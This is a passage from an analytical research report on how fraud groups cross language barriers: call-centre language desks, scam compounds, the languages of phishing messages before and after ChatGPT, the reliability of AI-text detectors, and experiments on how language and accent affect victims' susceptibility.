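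Legitimate call centres in India have handled calls from American and British customers since the 1990s, so fraudsters could hire people already trained to deal with customers in English over the phone. *Recent trends in Social Engineering Scams* (2021) locates calls impersonating the American tax authority in India, and fake technical support in India and Nigeria. It takes these locations from earlier reports, so it doesn't show how much of the fraud comes from each country.

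The paper also advises people to listen for the caller's accent. This probably works better against fake tax officials than fake support technicians, because Americans often speak to Indian staff when they ring a real helpline but would find an Indian accent odd in a tax official. Indian centres that targeted Japan needed Japanese speakers, so Indian English was of little use to them.

### Call centres with a desk for each language

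Investment-fraud call centres routinely hired staff for their language skills. Israel was the centre of this industry until 2017, when it banned trading in binary options, which are bets on whether a price will rise or fall. Many fraudsters then opened call centres in Ukraine, Bulgaria, Georgia and Albania, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. Few of their victims lived nearby, so they needed staff who spoke foreign languages.

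OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* (2020) uses documents and hidden-camera footage from an employee to describe one such business, Milton Group. Staff sat at separate desks for each language and made up to 300 calls a day. Most were young Ukrainians or migrants from the Middle East and Africa. A Senegalese man on the German desk called himself "Todd Kaiser". The most successful salesman was an Iranian who called himself "William Bradley" and, according to the employee, brought in $450,000 a month.

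These callers didn't need to sound native because they claimed to work for an international investment firm in Western Europe, where a foreign accent is normal. A Senegalese man who learned German as an adult could do this job, but would have had more trouble posing as a policeman from Munich.

A whiteboard in the Kyiv office gave monthly sales targets of $40,000 for the Russian market, $60,000 for the Spanish one and $100,000 for the English-speaking desk. Russian speakers must have been the easiest to find there, yet managers expected the Russian market to bring in the least. They sought out English and Spanish speakers because victims who spoke those languages had more money.

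Two later investigations found similar desks. *Scam Empire*, a 2025 investigation by OCCRP, Swedish Television and other media, used leaked files from two groups of call centres. *Behind the scam* (Peigné, Dragojlo and McNamara, 2025) covered centres in Belgrade that police raided in January 2023.

| Location | Desks | Money taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyiv | Russian, English, Italian, Spanish and German, among others | €65 million in 2019, according to what managers told staff |
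| Tbilisi | German, English, Spanish and Russian | $35.3 million from over 6,000 people, May 2022 to February 2025 |
| Belgrade | Five teams, covering German speakers, Scandinavia and English-speaking countries, among others | About €250 million from 70,000 people, estimated for the whole international network |

The speakers cost little compared with what they brought in. The Tbilisi group had about 85 employees in April 2024, including office staff. If that number was typical, the group took in roughly $12,000 per employee per month. Some of this went on advertising and moving the money, but enough was left to pay good wages. In Belgrade, where the average wage was about €700 a month, one agent received a bonus of €84,000 for November 2022.

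A desk working in one language could also reach victims in many countries. Most victims of the *Scam Empire* groups lived in Canada, Spain, Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the European Press Prize's *Scam empire*. The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025) identified hundreds of Irish victims of call centres in Georgia and Serbia. Ireland has only about five million people, but a group that already sold to Britons could target them at almost no extra cost. The Kyiv centre also defrauded Swedes, including a retired carpenter near the Arctic Circle who lost about $41,000. OCCRP mentions no Swedish desk, so the callers may have used English.

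Leaked files are better evidence than police cases in one respect, because they list people who never went to the police. But they describe only the firms whose data leaked. Qurium warns that the *Scam Empire* files are too limited to show the full size of even the two operations they cover.

### Recruitment into scam compounds

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia get speakers on a larger scale, partly by force. The UN human rights office estimates that about 300,000 people work in the region's scam industry (Wu, 2026, *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border*). Wu visited a compound at O'Smach in Cambodia that had housed at least 10,000 people. The desks held scripts and notes in Chinese for defrauding Americans, including a 24-page life story for an invented widow called Mila.

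The people who planned this fraud evidently worked in Chinese, so someone had to translate Mila into English. The papers don't show whether that was a worker who knew English or one with a translation app. A compound with a large workforce from many countries has a choice of languages, but a head count doesn't show how many workers were there because of the languages they spoke.

Recruitment of South Koreans is a clearer case, since Korean is of little use to a gang except for defrauding Koreans. Some went willingly, and gangs held others captive. A joint task force of South Korean and Cambodian police started work in December 2025. The Korea Times' *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026) reports that the task force rescued ten South Koreans from scam centres in its first year. Reports of South Koreans kidnapped or detained in such cases fell from 477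 before the launch to 33 afterwards. Gangs have also recruited speakers of much smaller languages, including Estonian.

Police pressure of this kind makes speakers more expensive, because recruits become warier and gangs have to move. Oh Seong-taek (2026) reports in *“일단 모텔로 가세요”…58억 뜯은 ‘셀프감금’ 보이스피싱 조직* that one voice phishing gang left Southeast Asia for Kazakhstan to escape the police, then took about 5.8 billion won from some 100 people. The move probably took time and money, but the gang could still defraud Koreans. South Korean and Kazakh police eventually caught 14 members in Kazakhstan.

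### What the cases leave out

Almost every case above involves both a shared language and some other link between fraudsters and victims. The Kyiv centre offers a little evidence for telling their effects apart. Language determined which countries the centre could call, but managers chose among those countries on other grounds. They told staff not to call Ukrainians, with whom most of the staff shared a language, or Americans, the largest and richest English-speaking market. Fear of the police is a likely reason in both cases. An American court had convicted the head of a similar Israeli company the year before.

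Which cases become known also depends on police cooperation. German and Turkish officers have run joint raids for years, so fraud calls from Turkey are well documented. German-speaking callers in a country that refuses such cooperation would rarely appear in the record.

A more serious gap is the lack of evidence about groups that never found speakers. A gang that considered targeting Iceland in 2012, looked for Icelandic callers and gave up would have left no victims and no police file. Case studies of successful recruitment can't show how often this happened, so they would make the language barrier look low even if it had stopped most attempts.

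The list of desks is indirect evidence that fraud groups favoured large markets. English, Spanish, German, Russian, Italian and French each have tens of millions of speakers or more. The smallest market with its own team was Scandinavia, a rich region with over 20 million people, most of whom also know English. None of the investigations mentions a desk for a language as small as Icelandic or Estonian. Such desks may have existed without attracting journalists, but there were probably few, because a gang would have had to find, train and house speakers for a market it could soon use up. Five callers making 300 calls a day each could ring every person in Iceland once, including children, in about 270 working days.

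### A wall or a cost

Gangs could overcome the language barrier for large languages at modest cost. They recruited native Korean speakers through job advertisements and flew them in, and they hired German and English speakers for a small part of their income. Gangs that lacked such speakers could still choose a role that explained a foreign accent, or call in English and lose the people who didn't understand it. A very small language may have too few speakers to repay the cost of hiring callers, so the barrier would have been nearly impassable, at least in frauds that need long conversations or phone calls.

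In South Korea, Germany or Britain, the right comparison for an AI caller is therefore often a hired human caller, but in Iceland it may be no call at all.

Employing speakers also carries risks that wages don't reflect. An employee gave Milton Group's files to the press, and the South Korean caller in China left to set up a rival business. Callers can also testify against their bosses if police catch them. Software has none of these drawbacks, so a gang might prefer it even at the same price. But at least one gang still seemed to think native speakers were worth the expense and the risk in late 2026. That September, Thai police raided a luxury house south of Bangkok and detained 12 South Koreans and one Chinese national, who had allegedly been posing as prosecutors on the phone. The Korea Times' *12 Koreans arrested in Thailand over alleged voice phishing operation* (2026) reports that the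 house also contained scripts and a list of Korean victims.

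## The languages in which scam messages are written

If software has made it easy for scammers to write fluently in foreign languages, people in Japan, Brazil or Iceland should be getting more scam messages in their own language than they did a few years ago. Collections of real messages can test this more directly than police cases, because they include messages from failed frauds and from gangs that nobody caught. But the best collection predates ChatGPT, and no later one is closely comparable.

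### Emails to Gmail users in 2020

*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at Google and Stanford University, analysed 1.2 billion malicious emails that private Gmail users received between April 7 and August 31, 2020. About 532 million were phishing emails, defined as those with a link that Google's Safe Browsing service had identified as a phishing page. The other 680 million had attachments that Gmail's scanners recognised as malware. Gmail detected the language of about 89% of the emails and assigned each recipient to the country they opened their account from.

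English accounted for 83% of the phishing emails and 97% of the malware emails worldwide. These figures are a poor measure of the language barrier because they depend heavily on where the recipients live, and the United States alone received 28% of the phishing emails. The shares within each country are more useful.

| Country | Local language | Share in the local language, phishing and malware together | Share in the local language, phishing alone |
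| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Japanese | 78% | 79% |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 67% | 70% |
| France | French | 34% | 62% |
| Spain | Spanish | 7% | 16% |
| Netherlands | Dutch | 7% | 9% |

The last column is the better guide, because the malware senders seem to have paid little attention to language. Of the malware emails sent to Spain, 27% were in French and 1% in Spanish, while 99% of those sent to France were in English.

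Japan already received the second-most phishing emails of any country, 49 million in under five months. At the shares above, about 39 million of them were in Japanese and fewer than 10 million in English. With the English ones alone, Japan would have ranked roughly level with Canada. Fraudsters had therefore overcome the language barrier to Japan on a large scale more than two years before ChatGPT, and the 2025 surge in phishing aimed at Japan added to an already high volume.

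The study can't show how the scammers crossed the language barrier. The Japanese emails could have come from native speakers, translation software or kits with ready-made templates. In Brazil, many of the senders may have been Brazilians, who faced no language barrier.

The differences between countries are also hard to explain by the number of people who speak each language. Spanish has far more speakers than Japanese, yet only 16% of the phishing emails sent to Spain were in Spanish. The low Dutch share is easier to explain, since most Dutch people read English well. A few large campaigns may have affected some of these figures, because the largest 10% of campaigns accounted for 76% of the phishing emails.

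A less common language didn't keep malicious email away altogether, either. In an average week, the odds that a Gmail user in Finland received at least one such email were 1.57 times those of a user in the United States. This ratio varied greatly from week to week, and the study doesn't report how many of the emails to Finland were in Finnish.

Simoiu and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the pandemic months they studied. Their definition of phishing also excludes emails without a link, which leaves out most BEC emails and the opening messages of romance fraud. The study therefore covers the kind of fraud that needs the least language skill.

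### Earlier translated spam

Spammers were probably using translation software at least a decade earlier. In July 2009, the email-security company MessageLabs found that 53% of spam in France was in French, 46% in Germany was in German, and 25% in the Netherlands was in Dutch (Infosecurity Magazine, *Latest MessageLabs intelligence report*). Three or four years before, only 1% or 2% of spam worldwide was in a language other than English (InternetNews, *Spam Learns a New Language*). MessageLabs suspected that spammers were combining templates with automatic translation, but it inferred this from the messages.

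The French figures of 53% in 2009 and 62% in 2020, and the Dutch figures of 25% and 9%, aren't evidence of a trend, because the earlier figures cover all spam, including advertisements for real products, and come from a different company's filters. The 2009 figures do show that the poor phrase-based translation of the time didn't stop people from sending spam in languages other than English.

Scam texts sent before ChatGPT were often local too. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2022), in *Clues in Tweets*, collected 21,918 spam texts that people had posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2021, most of them fraudulent. English made up 42%, Indonesian 25%, Spanish 10% and Dutch 8%. Most of the organisations the senders impersonated were local or national, such as the Dutch bank Rabobank and the Dutch postal company PostNL. Of the 280 campaigns the researchers identified, 53 sent similar messages in more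 than one language, as one would expect if templates are easy to translate.

The 8% for Dutch texts is a share of all texts in the collection, while the 9% for phishing emails in the Netherlands is a share within one country, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The Twitter figures are skewed. The researchers searched for English words such as "spam", "phishing" and "sms", so they found more posts in languages that have borrowed these words. People also often posted a text to alert the company it impersonated, which probably favoured texts impersonating local companies.

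### Collections since ChatGPT

The finding mentioned earlier, that most tracked email fraud is still in English, comes from Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2025* (2025), which covers March 2024 to February 2025. The report gives no percentage, so the share could be 55% or 95%. Its one detailed example in another language is a fraudster who writes in French to people in France, and sometimes Canada, telling them to pay their next rent into a new account. Proofpoint thinks AI may have helped write these emails because some of the phrasing is unusual, but older translation software or a person with imperfect French could equally have produced it. The Proofpoint executive who wrote in Khaleej Times described a "growing wave" of attempts in other languages but gave no counts.

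Another vendor's figures seem to conflict with this, but they count the languages that targets speak rather than the languages of the messages. Digitalisation World's *The emerging trends of VIPRE's Q2 2025 email threat landscape report* says that English-speaking executives made up 42% of BEC targets in the second quarter of 2025, and calls Scandinavia a prime target. If that is right, most targets spoke another language, but a Danish executive can receive a fraudulent email in English. The two companies also protect different customers, so both figures could be correct.

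*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, a study of scam messages on Reddit, covers 175,430 exchanges from June 2020 to December 2025, including more than two years before ChatGPT's release and more than three years after it. The study can't show how the mix of languages changed over that period, because the researchers removed all text that wasn't in English. They removed only 2,156 rows, about 0.6% of the total, which reflects their choice of English-language forums and a user base mostly in the United States and Canada.

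The Reddit data is more useful for comparing types of fraud. Reports of scams that ask for a reply grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams built around a link. This fits the prediction that LLMs help most where a fraud needs conversation. Growth in the forums alone wouldn't explain the difference, but a change in what people choose to post could, and so could the expansion of scam compounds. Since every message is in English, any help from AI may have saved labour for people who could already write the language.

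Counting the languages in a collection doesn't help much either. Tang and colleagues found 75. Agarwal, Papasavva and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Smishing*, found 66 in more than 64,500 reports from five public forums, a collection almost three times as large. The security company Cofense counted malicious email campaigns in 24 languages in its report *International Threats How Malware Campaigns Vary Across Non English Languages*. The five most common besides English were Spanish, Italian, French, Portuguese and German, but Turkish was in the top five in another Cofense report, *International Threats Themes for Regional Phishing Campaigns*. Cofense warns that its volumes by language probably depend more on which of its customers report emails than on what fraudsters send.

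Even the researcher's location can change the result. *Typosquatting for Fun and Profit* (2020) found that fraudulent websites displayed many more German pop-up messages when the researchers connected from Austria, because some of the sites chose a language based on the visitor's location. A team running the same scan from the United States would have concluded that the fraudsters wrote less German.

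### How much of the text AI writes

Other studies estimate how many malicious emails LLMs wrote. The largest is by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda, which supplied emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by the last month LLMs wrote 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the LLM-written share of spam rose steadily until early 2024, jumped that March, and fluctuated from July.

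An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that an LLM wrote a text. Some detectors learn from examples of human and LLM writing. Others measure how predictable each word is, because LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Researchers have to decide which scores count as AI-written, and for that they need texts whose origin they know. The Barracuda team assumed that people had written the emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those that the detector flagged counted as a false alarm.

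The false-alarm rate matters because the share of emails that a detector flags isn't the share that AI wrote. If p is the true share of AI-written emails, t the share of them that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate on human writing, then the flagged share q is

q = p × t + (1 − p) × f,

and the true share is

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails in English and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 30% of this month's emails, AI wrote about 37% of them. Now suppose the same detector is run on Icelandic emails, where it wrongly flags 10% of human writing, but the AI share is still calculated with the English rates. Even if AI had written none of the emails, the estimate would be 11%.

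Detectors are probably less accurate outside English, partly because they have fewer examples to learn from and partly because a language model trained on little Icelandic is bad at estimating how predictable an Icelandic word is. Researchers are still building the data needed to measure the problem. *ALHD* (2025) introduces a large dataset for testing detectors on Arabic and calls the need for reliable methods in that language urgent.

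Spam sent before ChatGPT is also a less reliable sample of human writing in languages other than English. People probably wrote nearly all the English spam from those years, but some of the Icelandic or Japanese spam came from translation software, which also tends to choose likely words. A detector that flags translated text would raise many false alarms, and a stricter threshold would make it miss more LLM text. Measuring fluency uplift outside English would require a detector that can tell LLM text from older machine translation, which is harder than telling it from human writing.

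The 51% figure mainly concerns English, since most recipients in Barracuda's data were in countries where English is widely spoken. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded variants of one message, which suggests the senders were testing which version got through. According to the study's lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering, attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and haven't changed their strategies.

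Using AI to correct a foreign spammer's English could produce some fluency uplift even in the United States, whereas using it to write fifty variants of an email only saves labour. The study can't separate these uses by the sender's native language, because that language is unknown. It also doesn't show that the spam would have gone unsent without AI. The much lower share in BEC is a little surprising, because a fraudster has more to gain from a flawless email to a treasurer than from flawless spam. Perhaps the people who run BEC already wrote well enough.

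Estimates from other sources differ a great deal. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, from a company that sells security training, says AI-written emails held steady at 1% to 4% of the threats reported to it, then rose to 56% in December 2025 and fell to 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt counts only emails that got past a filter and were then reported by an employee, so its figures may differ from Barracuda's. But a few very large campaigns, or a change to one popular phishing kit, would explain the jump better than thousands of separate fraudsters all taking up AI in one month and partly giving it up in the next.

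### Messages that filters miss

Most counts of malicious email include only what a filter caught. If the filter recognises malicious email better in English than in other languages, the count reflects that difference as well as what fraudsters sent.

Suppose people in Finland receive 1,000 fraudulent emails in English and 500 in Finnish, and a filter catches 95% of the English emails but only 50% of the Finnish ones. The company that runs the filter counts 950 English and 250 Finnish emails, and reports that 21% of the fraud is in Finnish, when the true share is 33%. A year later, the company improves the filter so that it catches 90% of the Finnish emails. The Finnish count rises from 250 to 450, an 80% increase, although fraudsters sent the same number as before. If the company used an LLM to help train the new filter, the apparent increase would also coincide with the spread of AI.

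In *Non-English spam* (2008), Sharma, Yang and Wallace, then at Proofpoint, reported that they were already seeing spam in Finnish, Danish, Norwegian and Thai. A filter had to identify the language and handle different character sets before it could classify the content.

In *PhishLLM* (2026), Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui measured how poorly a phishing detector can perform in a language it wasn't trained on. They used LLMs to produce 9,159 Japanese emails, 61% of them phishing. They then trained six models on phishing data with different proportions of Japanese and English and tested them on the Japanese emails. The models trained without Japanese examples classified only 42% to 55% of the emails correctly, while a program that labeled every email phishing would have got about 61% right. When Japanese made up 10% of the training data, accuracy rose to between 76% and 89%, and when it made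 up half, the best model reached 95%. An earlier English study had reached 99.4%.

The size of this improvement is doubtful, however. Specially trained versions of two LLMs wrote the phishing emails and the original versions wrote the legitimate ones, so a detector could have scored well by learning to tell the versions apart, without learning anything about Japanese phishing. The researchers also had only 20 real phishing emails to start from, and had left out any that showed signs of translation software. Real Japanese phishing may be clumsier, and easier or harder to catch. The poor results without Japanese training data are more believable, since those detectors had no chance to learn the quirks of the test emails. A commercial filter probably does better than these models, though, because it also checks links and senders, while they saw only text.

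Gmail's phishing labels depended on links and its malware labels on attachments, which a filter can check without understanding the email's text. The shares from 2020 should therefore be fairly robust, although Simoiu and colleagues caution that detection may have been more accurate in some regions than in others. Proofpoint's fraud figures depend more on language, because its system analyses the wording of emails that have no link or attachment. Its customers also include 85 of the 100 largest American companies, whose staff mostly work in English. For both reasons, Proofpoint would find mostly English fraud regardless of what fraudsters were sending elsewhere.

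Conversational fraud is hard to detect even in English. In the Reddit study, the tools did worst on scams that ask for a reply, and GPT-5 classified 18.8% of all scam messages as harmless. A romance-baiting opener in Estonian is therefore likely to be missing from the data for two reasons, its language and its conversational form, even though AI should have made such messages much easier to follow up.

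*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on phishing by text message, found that good labelled datasets for training filters are very scarce in languages other than English, including widely spoken ones such as Mandarin, Spanish and French.

### The figures that would settle it

The most useful addition would be a monthly series, starting in January 2019, of the languages in which people in each country receive scam messages. Researchers could then compare what fraudsters managed with older translation software and hired speakers before November 2022 with what they did afterward. The series would start too late to capture the arrival of good Icelandic translation around 2018, but it would cover the whole period of LLMs.

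Suppose Icelandic made up 40% of the phishing sent to Iceland in 2021 and 42% in 2025. LLMs would then have done little to change which language fraudsters chose, though they may have improved the writing. If the share had instead risen from 5% to 40%, researchers would need to check the number of messages per person in each language. If Icelandic messages had increased while English ones held steady, people would be receiving more phishing. If English messages had fallen by as much as Icelandic ones rose, fraudsters would only have switched languages.

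The series would need to treat phishing, BEC and scams that ask for a reply separately, since LLMs should affect them differently. It would also have to hold detection constant. Researchers could run a single filter over stored messages from every year, or they could have native speakers check a random sample in each language, including messages that the filter let through, and correct the counts for what it missed. The same speakers could grade how native each message sounds without knowing when it was sent, which would reveal improvements in quality that don't show up in each language's share of messages. Experiments such as the one by Spero, Seow and colleagues in *Language as Lure* can test whether such improvements get more people to click.

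The usual public statistics can't fill this gap. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, compiles the phishing emails and links that its members and the public report. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) says phishing by text message rose 40% from one quarter to the next, but that figure combines all languages.

Companies already hold much of the necessary data. Google had the language and the recipient's country for hundreds of millions of malicious emails in 2020, and would only need to publish the same table for other months. Mobile operators could publish similar figures for texts. One large operator gave researchers 1.35 million user reports covering four months for *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025). Privacy shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because the series needs only totals. The Gmail study reported no group of fewer than 50 users,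 and even Iceland would probably meet that minimum in most months.

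## Experiments on victims: own language, second language and accent

Writing in Finnish or Japanese helps a scammer only if people fall for such messages more often than they would for the same message in English. Counts of scam messages don't measure this, but researchers can test it by sending harmless imitations of a scam in two languages to similar groups of people and comparing the results.

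### A church agenda in two languages

Spero and colleagues ran such a test with the IT department of a Melanesian country's national government. Each month for four months, 2,000 government employees received a simulated phishing email in either English or the national language. All were fluent in both languages. The researchers recorded who opened the emails and who clicked the link.

Two of the four emails posed as company messages, one a delivery notice and one an advertisement for return flights from $89. The other two were personal requests. In one, someone called Sione asked the recipient to check an updated budget, and in the other, the sender asked for help reviewing a church agenda before Sunday's meeting.

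The church request was the most successful. University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* reports that more than 30% of the people who received it in the national language clicked, more than double the rate for the English version. If about 1,000 people received each version, that is at least 300 clicks against roughly 150, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The budget request in the national language was the other high-risk email. The researchers report an advantage for the national language in personal requests, but do not report one for the delivery notice or the airline offer.

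The researchers offer three explanations. First, people tend to react more emotionally in their first language and more analytically in a second, which psychologists call the foreign language effect. Second, Melanesian societies strongly value helping others. Third, people everywhere tend to favour members of their own group. The University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* describes a local concept, "one talk", which obliges people to help those who share their language. Giovanni Russello, who led the research, told PMN News in *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates* that thinking in a first language also reminds people of their upbringing, including how they learned to treat their elders.

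Group loyalty explains the pattern better than emotion alone, since a cheap flight appeals to emotion too. The national language can make Sione seem like a relative or neighbour, but it can't do that for an airline. One person wrote that the email was in the correct language and so "I assume was sent by a relative or friend of mine". Others thought scammers wouldn't use their language, a belief that should have helped the fake airline as well. These comments come only from people who clicked, because the link led to the survey that collected them.

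The English church email may also have seemed odd to employees who normally discuss church in the national language, just as an English email from the club's manager would seem odd to an Icelandic treasurer. If so, part of the difference came from using the wrong language. With only two personal requests and two company emails, it is also hard to tell whether the personal tone or the particular topics mattered.

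### Other workplaces and countries

A Finnish master's thesis, *Phishing susceptibility rate for multinational organizations* (Purhonen, 2023), found a similar advantage at a multinational company whose security staff suspected that language affected their phishing tests. Employees received five simulated emails in either English or their local language, and the local-language emails were more successful. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on Melanesian customs. It may be larger outside multinationals, whose employees are used to emails in English and have less reason to find them odd.

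The size of the advantage in one workplace is a poor guide to its size in another. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that the rate at which people interact dangerously with phishing emails varies so much between organisations that one organisation's results don't hold across industries. The ratio between two languages could be steadier than the rates, since careless staff might click more in both languages, but the Melanesian ratio of two may still not apply to Icelandic football clubs.

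Comparing people in different countries doesn't solve this problem. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) gave 300 Germans and 300 Japanese a phishing test that native speakers had translated, leaving only the web addresses unchanged. The Germans fell for fewer phishing links than Americans had in the original test, while the Japanese who received no help fell for slightly more. Everyone was reading their own language, so something else must explain the difference. Web addresses in the Latin alphabet may be harder for Japanese readers to check. To measure the effect of language, researchers have to vary it among otherwise similar people, as Spero and colleagues did.

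### Emails in a second language

Most people outside English-speaking countries receive phishing in both English and their own language. Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) surveyed 284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese, all non-native English speakers, for *Why They Ignore English Emails*. Participants were more likely to ignore an email without looking at it carefully if it was in English rather than their own language, especially if they lacked confidence in their English. The Germans and South Koreans generally followed the instructions in native-language emails, also without looking at them carefully.

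This came from a role-play exercise, in which participants said how they would handle emails in an imagined situation. They faced no consequences for following a suspicious instruction or ignoring a genuine email. At work, an employee who ignores every English email may soon be in trouble with a foreign customer. People are therefore probably less likely to ignore English emails at work than in the exercise, and also less likely to follow suspicious instructions.

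*Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2022) also lists five difficulties that participants reported in recognising English phishing. They had trouble understanding the content, noticing mistakes and unnatural wording, and finding similar cases. They were also unfamiliar with English phishing and paid less attention to English emails. Someone with these difficulties is safe while they ignore an English email but at a disadvantage once they read it.

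The risk may be different for people who know English well. In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, a conference poster, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 fluent English speakers living in the United States, showing them simulated phishing, ambiguous and legitimate emails. The sample had 100 native speakers each of English, Mandarin, Korean and Spanish. They found that the second-language speakers were at lower risk than the native English speakers.

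The second-language speakers were also wary of emails in their native language. An American bank normally writes to its customers in English, so an email from it in Korean would look odd, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the Melanesian result. The study doesn't show that speaking a second language protects people, because immigrants who are fluent in English may differ from other Americans in education, age or experience with scams.

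*Linguistic Hooks* (Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth et al., 2026) tested people with very different levels of English by sending them simulated phishing emails. The participants were 19 African refugees in Kansas, 142 African students and 184 US-born students who spoke only English. All the emails were in English, had no spelling or grammar mistakes, and named Wichita State University as the sender. The refugees received 12 emails in two weeks, and the students received one a week for four weeks.

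| | Refugees | African students | US-born students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails delivered | 228 | 568 | 736 |
| Opened | 73 (32%) | 145 (26%) | 406 (55%) |
| Link clicked | 4 (1.8%) | 36 (6.3%) | 68 (9.2%) |
| Clicks as a share of opened emails | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Personal data given | 0 | 15 (2.6%) | 25 (3.4%) |

The refugees gave away no data, but that doesn't show they were good at spotting phishing. In the larger group of 48 they came from, 65% said they couldn't read English well. They had also just attended workshops that covered online safety, and some had lost access to their new university email accounts. During the workshops, many readily handed the researchers their refugee travel documents. Menon and colleagues warn that phishing in the refugees' own languages could be more dangerous to them.

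A scammer wouldn't necessarily have to translate the email. The refugees' phones had translation software, so they could have translated an English email into Kiswahili themselves. Even so, few clicked, perhaps because people rarely bother to translate an email they have no reason to care about.

US-born students clicked on a larger share of the emails delivered to them than African students did, because they opened twice as large a share. But African students clicked more often once they had opened an email. Chance may account for some of this, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave data. Still, two studies of the same students could reach opposite conclusions about which group is at greater risk if one sent emails to their inboxes and the other sat them down to read the emails.

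### Spelling mistakes as a warning sign

Bad spelling and grammar are probably the best-known signs of a scam, and an LLM can remove them. How much this helps a fraudster depends on how many people the mistakes would have put off.

*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US standards agency NIST and Walmart's security researchers, tested 26 warning signs in phishing emails on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. The signs were of five types, including mistakes in the text and technical signs such as a strange sender address. Overall, 7.22% of employees clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 employees suggested that the type of sign made no difference to clicking.

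Spelling mistakes therefore seem to put off about as many people as other warning signs. They may still put off quite a few, because this result compares types of signs with each other, not with a flawless email. The survey also covers only about 6% of the employees tested, and those who answered may have paid more attention to the email than the rest.

If mistakes in an email deter a share e of the people who would otherwise click, removing the mistakes multiplies clicks by 1 / (1 − e). If they deter one in ten, for example, correcting an email with a 7.22% click rate would raise the rate to 8.02%, or about 400 more clicks among 50,000 people. An experiment would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, far more than most phishing experiments have. Mistakes would have to deter half of would-be clickers for correcting them to double the click rate, as using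 the national language did for the church email.

In *Forest or trees?*, Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which signs people use to identify phishing and found evidence of global processing, meaning that people judge an email as a whole rather than checking for one mistake at a time. A misspelled word may therefore matter less than whether the request makes sense coming from that sender. This could explain why, in 2019, Icelanders fell for emails that showed signs of Google Translate.

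Menon and colleagues' results also suggest that people overlook obvious warnings. The students gave away data in response to 5.2% of the emails designed to be definitely suspicious, which openly demanded personal data such as a Social Security number, but only 0.9% of the mildly suspicious ones, which had flaws such as a missing comma. The comparison isn't a fair test of caution, because people are more likely to hand over data when someone asks for it, but an open demand for such data should still worry a reader more than a punctuation error.

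Language mistakes can only warn readers who notice them. The German, South Korean and Japanese participants in Hasegawa and colleagues' study had trouble noticing mistakes in English, so correcting a fraudster's English should do little to help deceive them. Correcting a fraudster's Korean should help more against South Koreans, who would notice an unnatural verb ending at once. An LLM's corrections are therefore likely to help most when the fraudster writes in the victim's native language.

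### Accents on the phone

Ray, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing*, recruited 140 people online, 35 each with English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi as their first language. Everyone heard two AI-voiced scam messages in English, one about a parcel and one about a new Medicare card. For participants whose first language wasn't English, one voice had an accent from their own language and the other had an American accent. Participants then rated how likely they would be to give their credit card details.

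Spanish and Chinese speakers were more willing to share their details with the American voice, by 23.7% and 8.7% respectively, but Hindi speakers preferred the voice with a Hindi accent. The first two groups may have trusted the American voice because they expected it on a call about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Why Hindi speakers differed is less clear, and with 35 people per group, the difference may not appear in a larger study.

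Saying that one might give a stranger a card number is also very different from doing it. Some participants distrusted the voices because they recognised them as artificial. This would probably matter less now. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults, found newer AI voices about as effective as human ones.

The native English speakers in Ray and colleagues' study heard only American voices, so their answers don't show how people react to a foreigner speaking their language. An earlier study, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019), compared accents in real phone calls. The researchers called the work phones of 3,000 staff at Arizona State University, who knew nothing about the study, and tested ten versions of the call on 300 people each. In two versions, a recorded human voice threatened a lawsuit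 over unpaid tax, with an American accent in one and an Indian accent in the other. Both then asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number.

Tu and colleagues single out only one factor as having a significant effect, a faked caller ID. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that some people said a foreign accent had added to their suspicions. Most survey respondents who received the tax calls already knew that the tax authority wouldn't call like this, so for many the accent may only have confirmed a suspicion.

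The experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect. Suppose 15 of the 300 people who heard the American voice had entered their digits, but only 7 of the 300 who heard the Indian one. The accent would have more than halved the caller's success rate, but a difference of eight people could be due to chance. The calls were also recordings, whereas a real voice phisher may have to answer questions for an hour, which gives the victim much longer to notice an accent or an odd phrase.

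### Ignoring, misjudging and trusting

These studies seem to disagree about whether people are safer in their first or second language. The disagreement mostly disappears once a scam is split into three steps:

share who fall for it = share who pay attention × share of those who think it is genuine × share of those who do what it asks.

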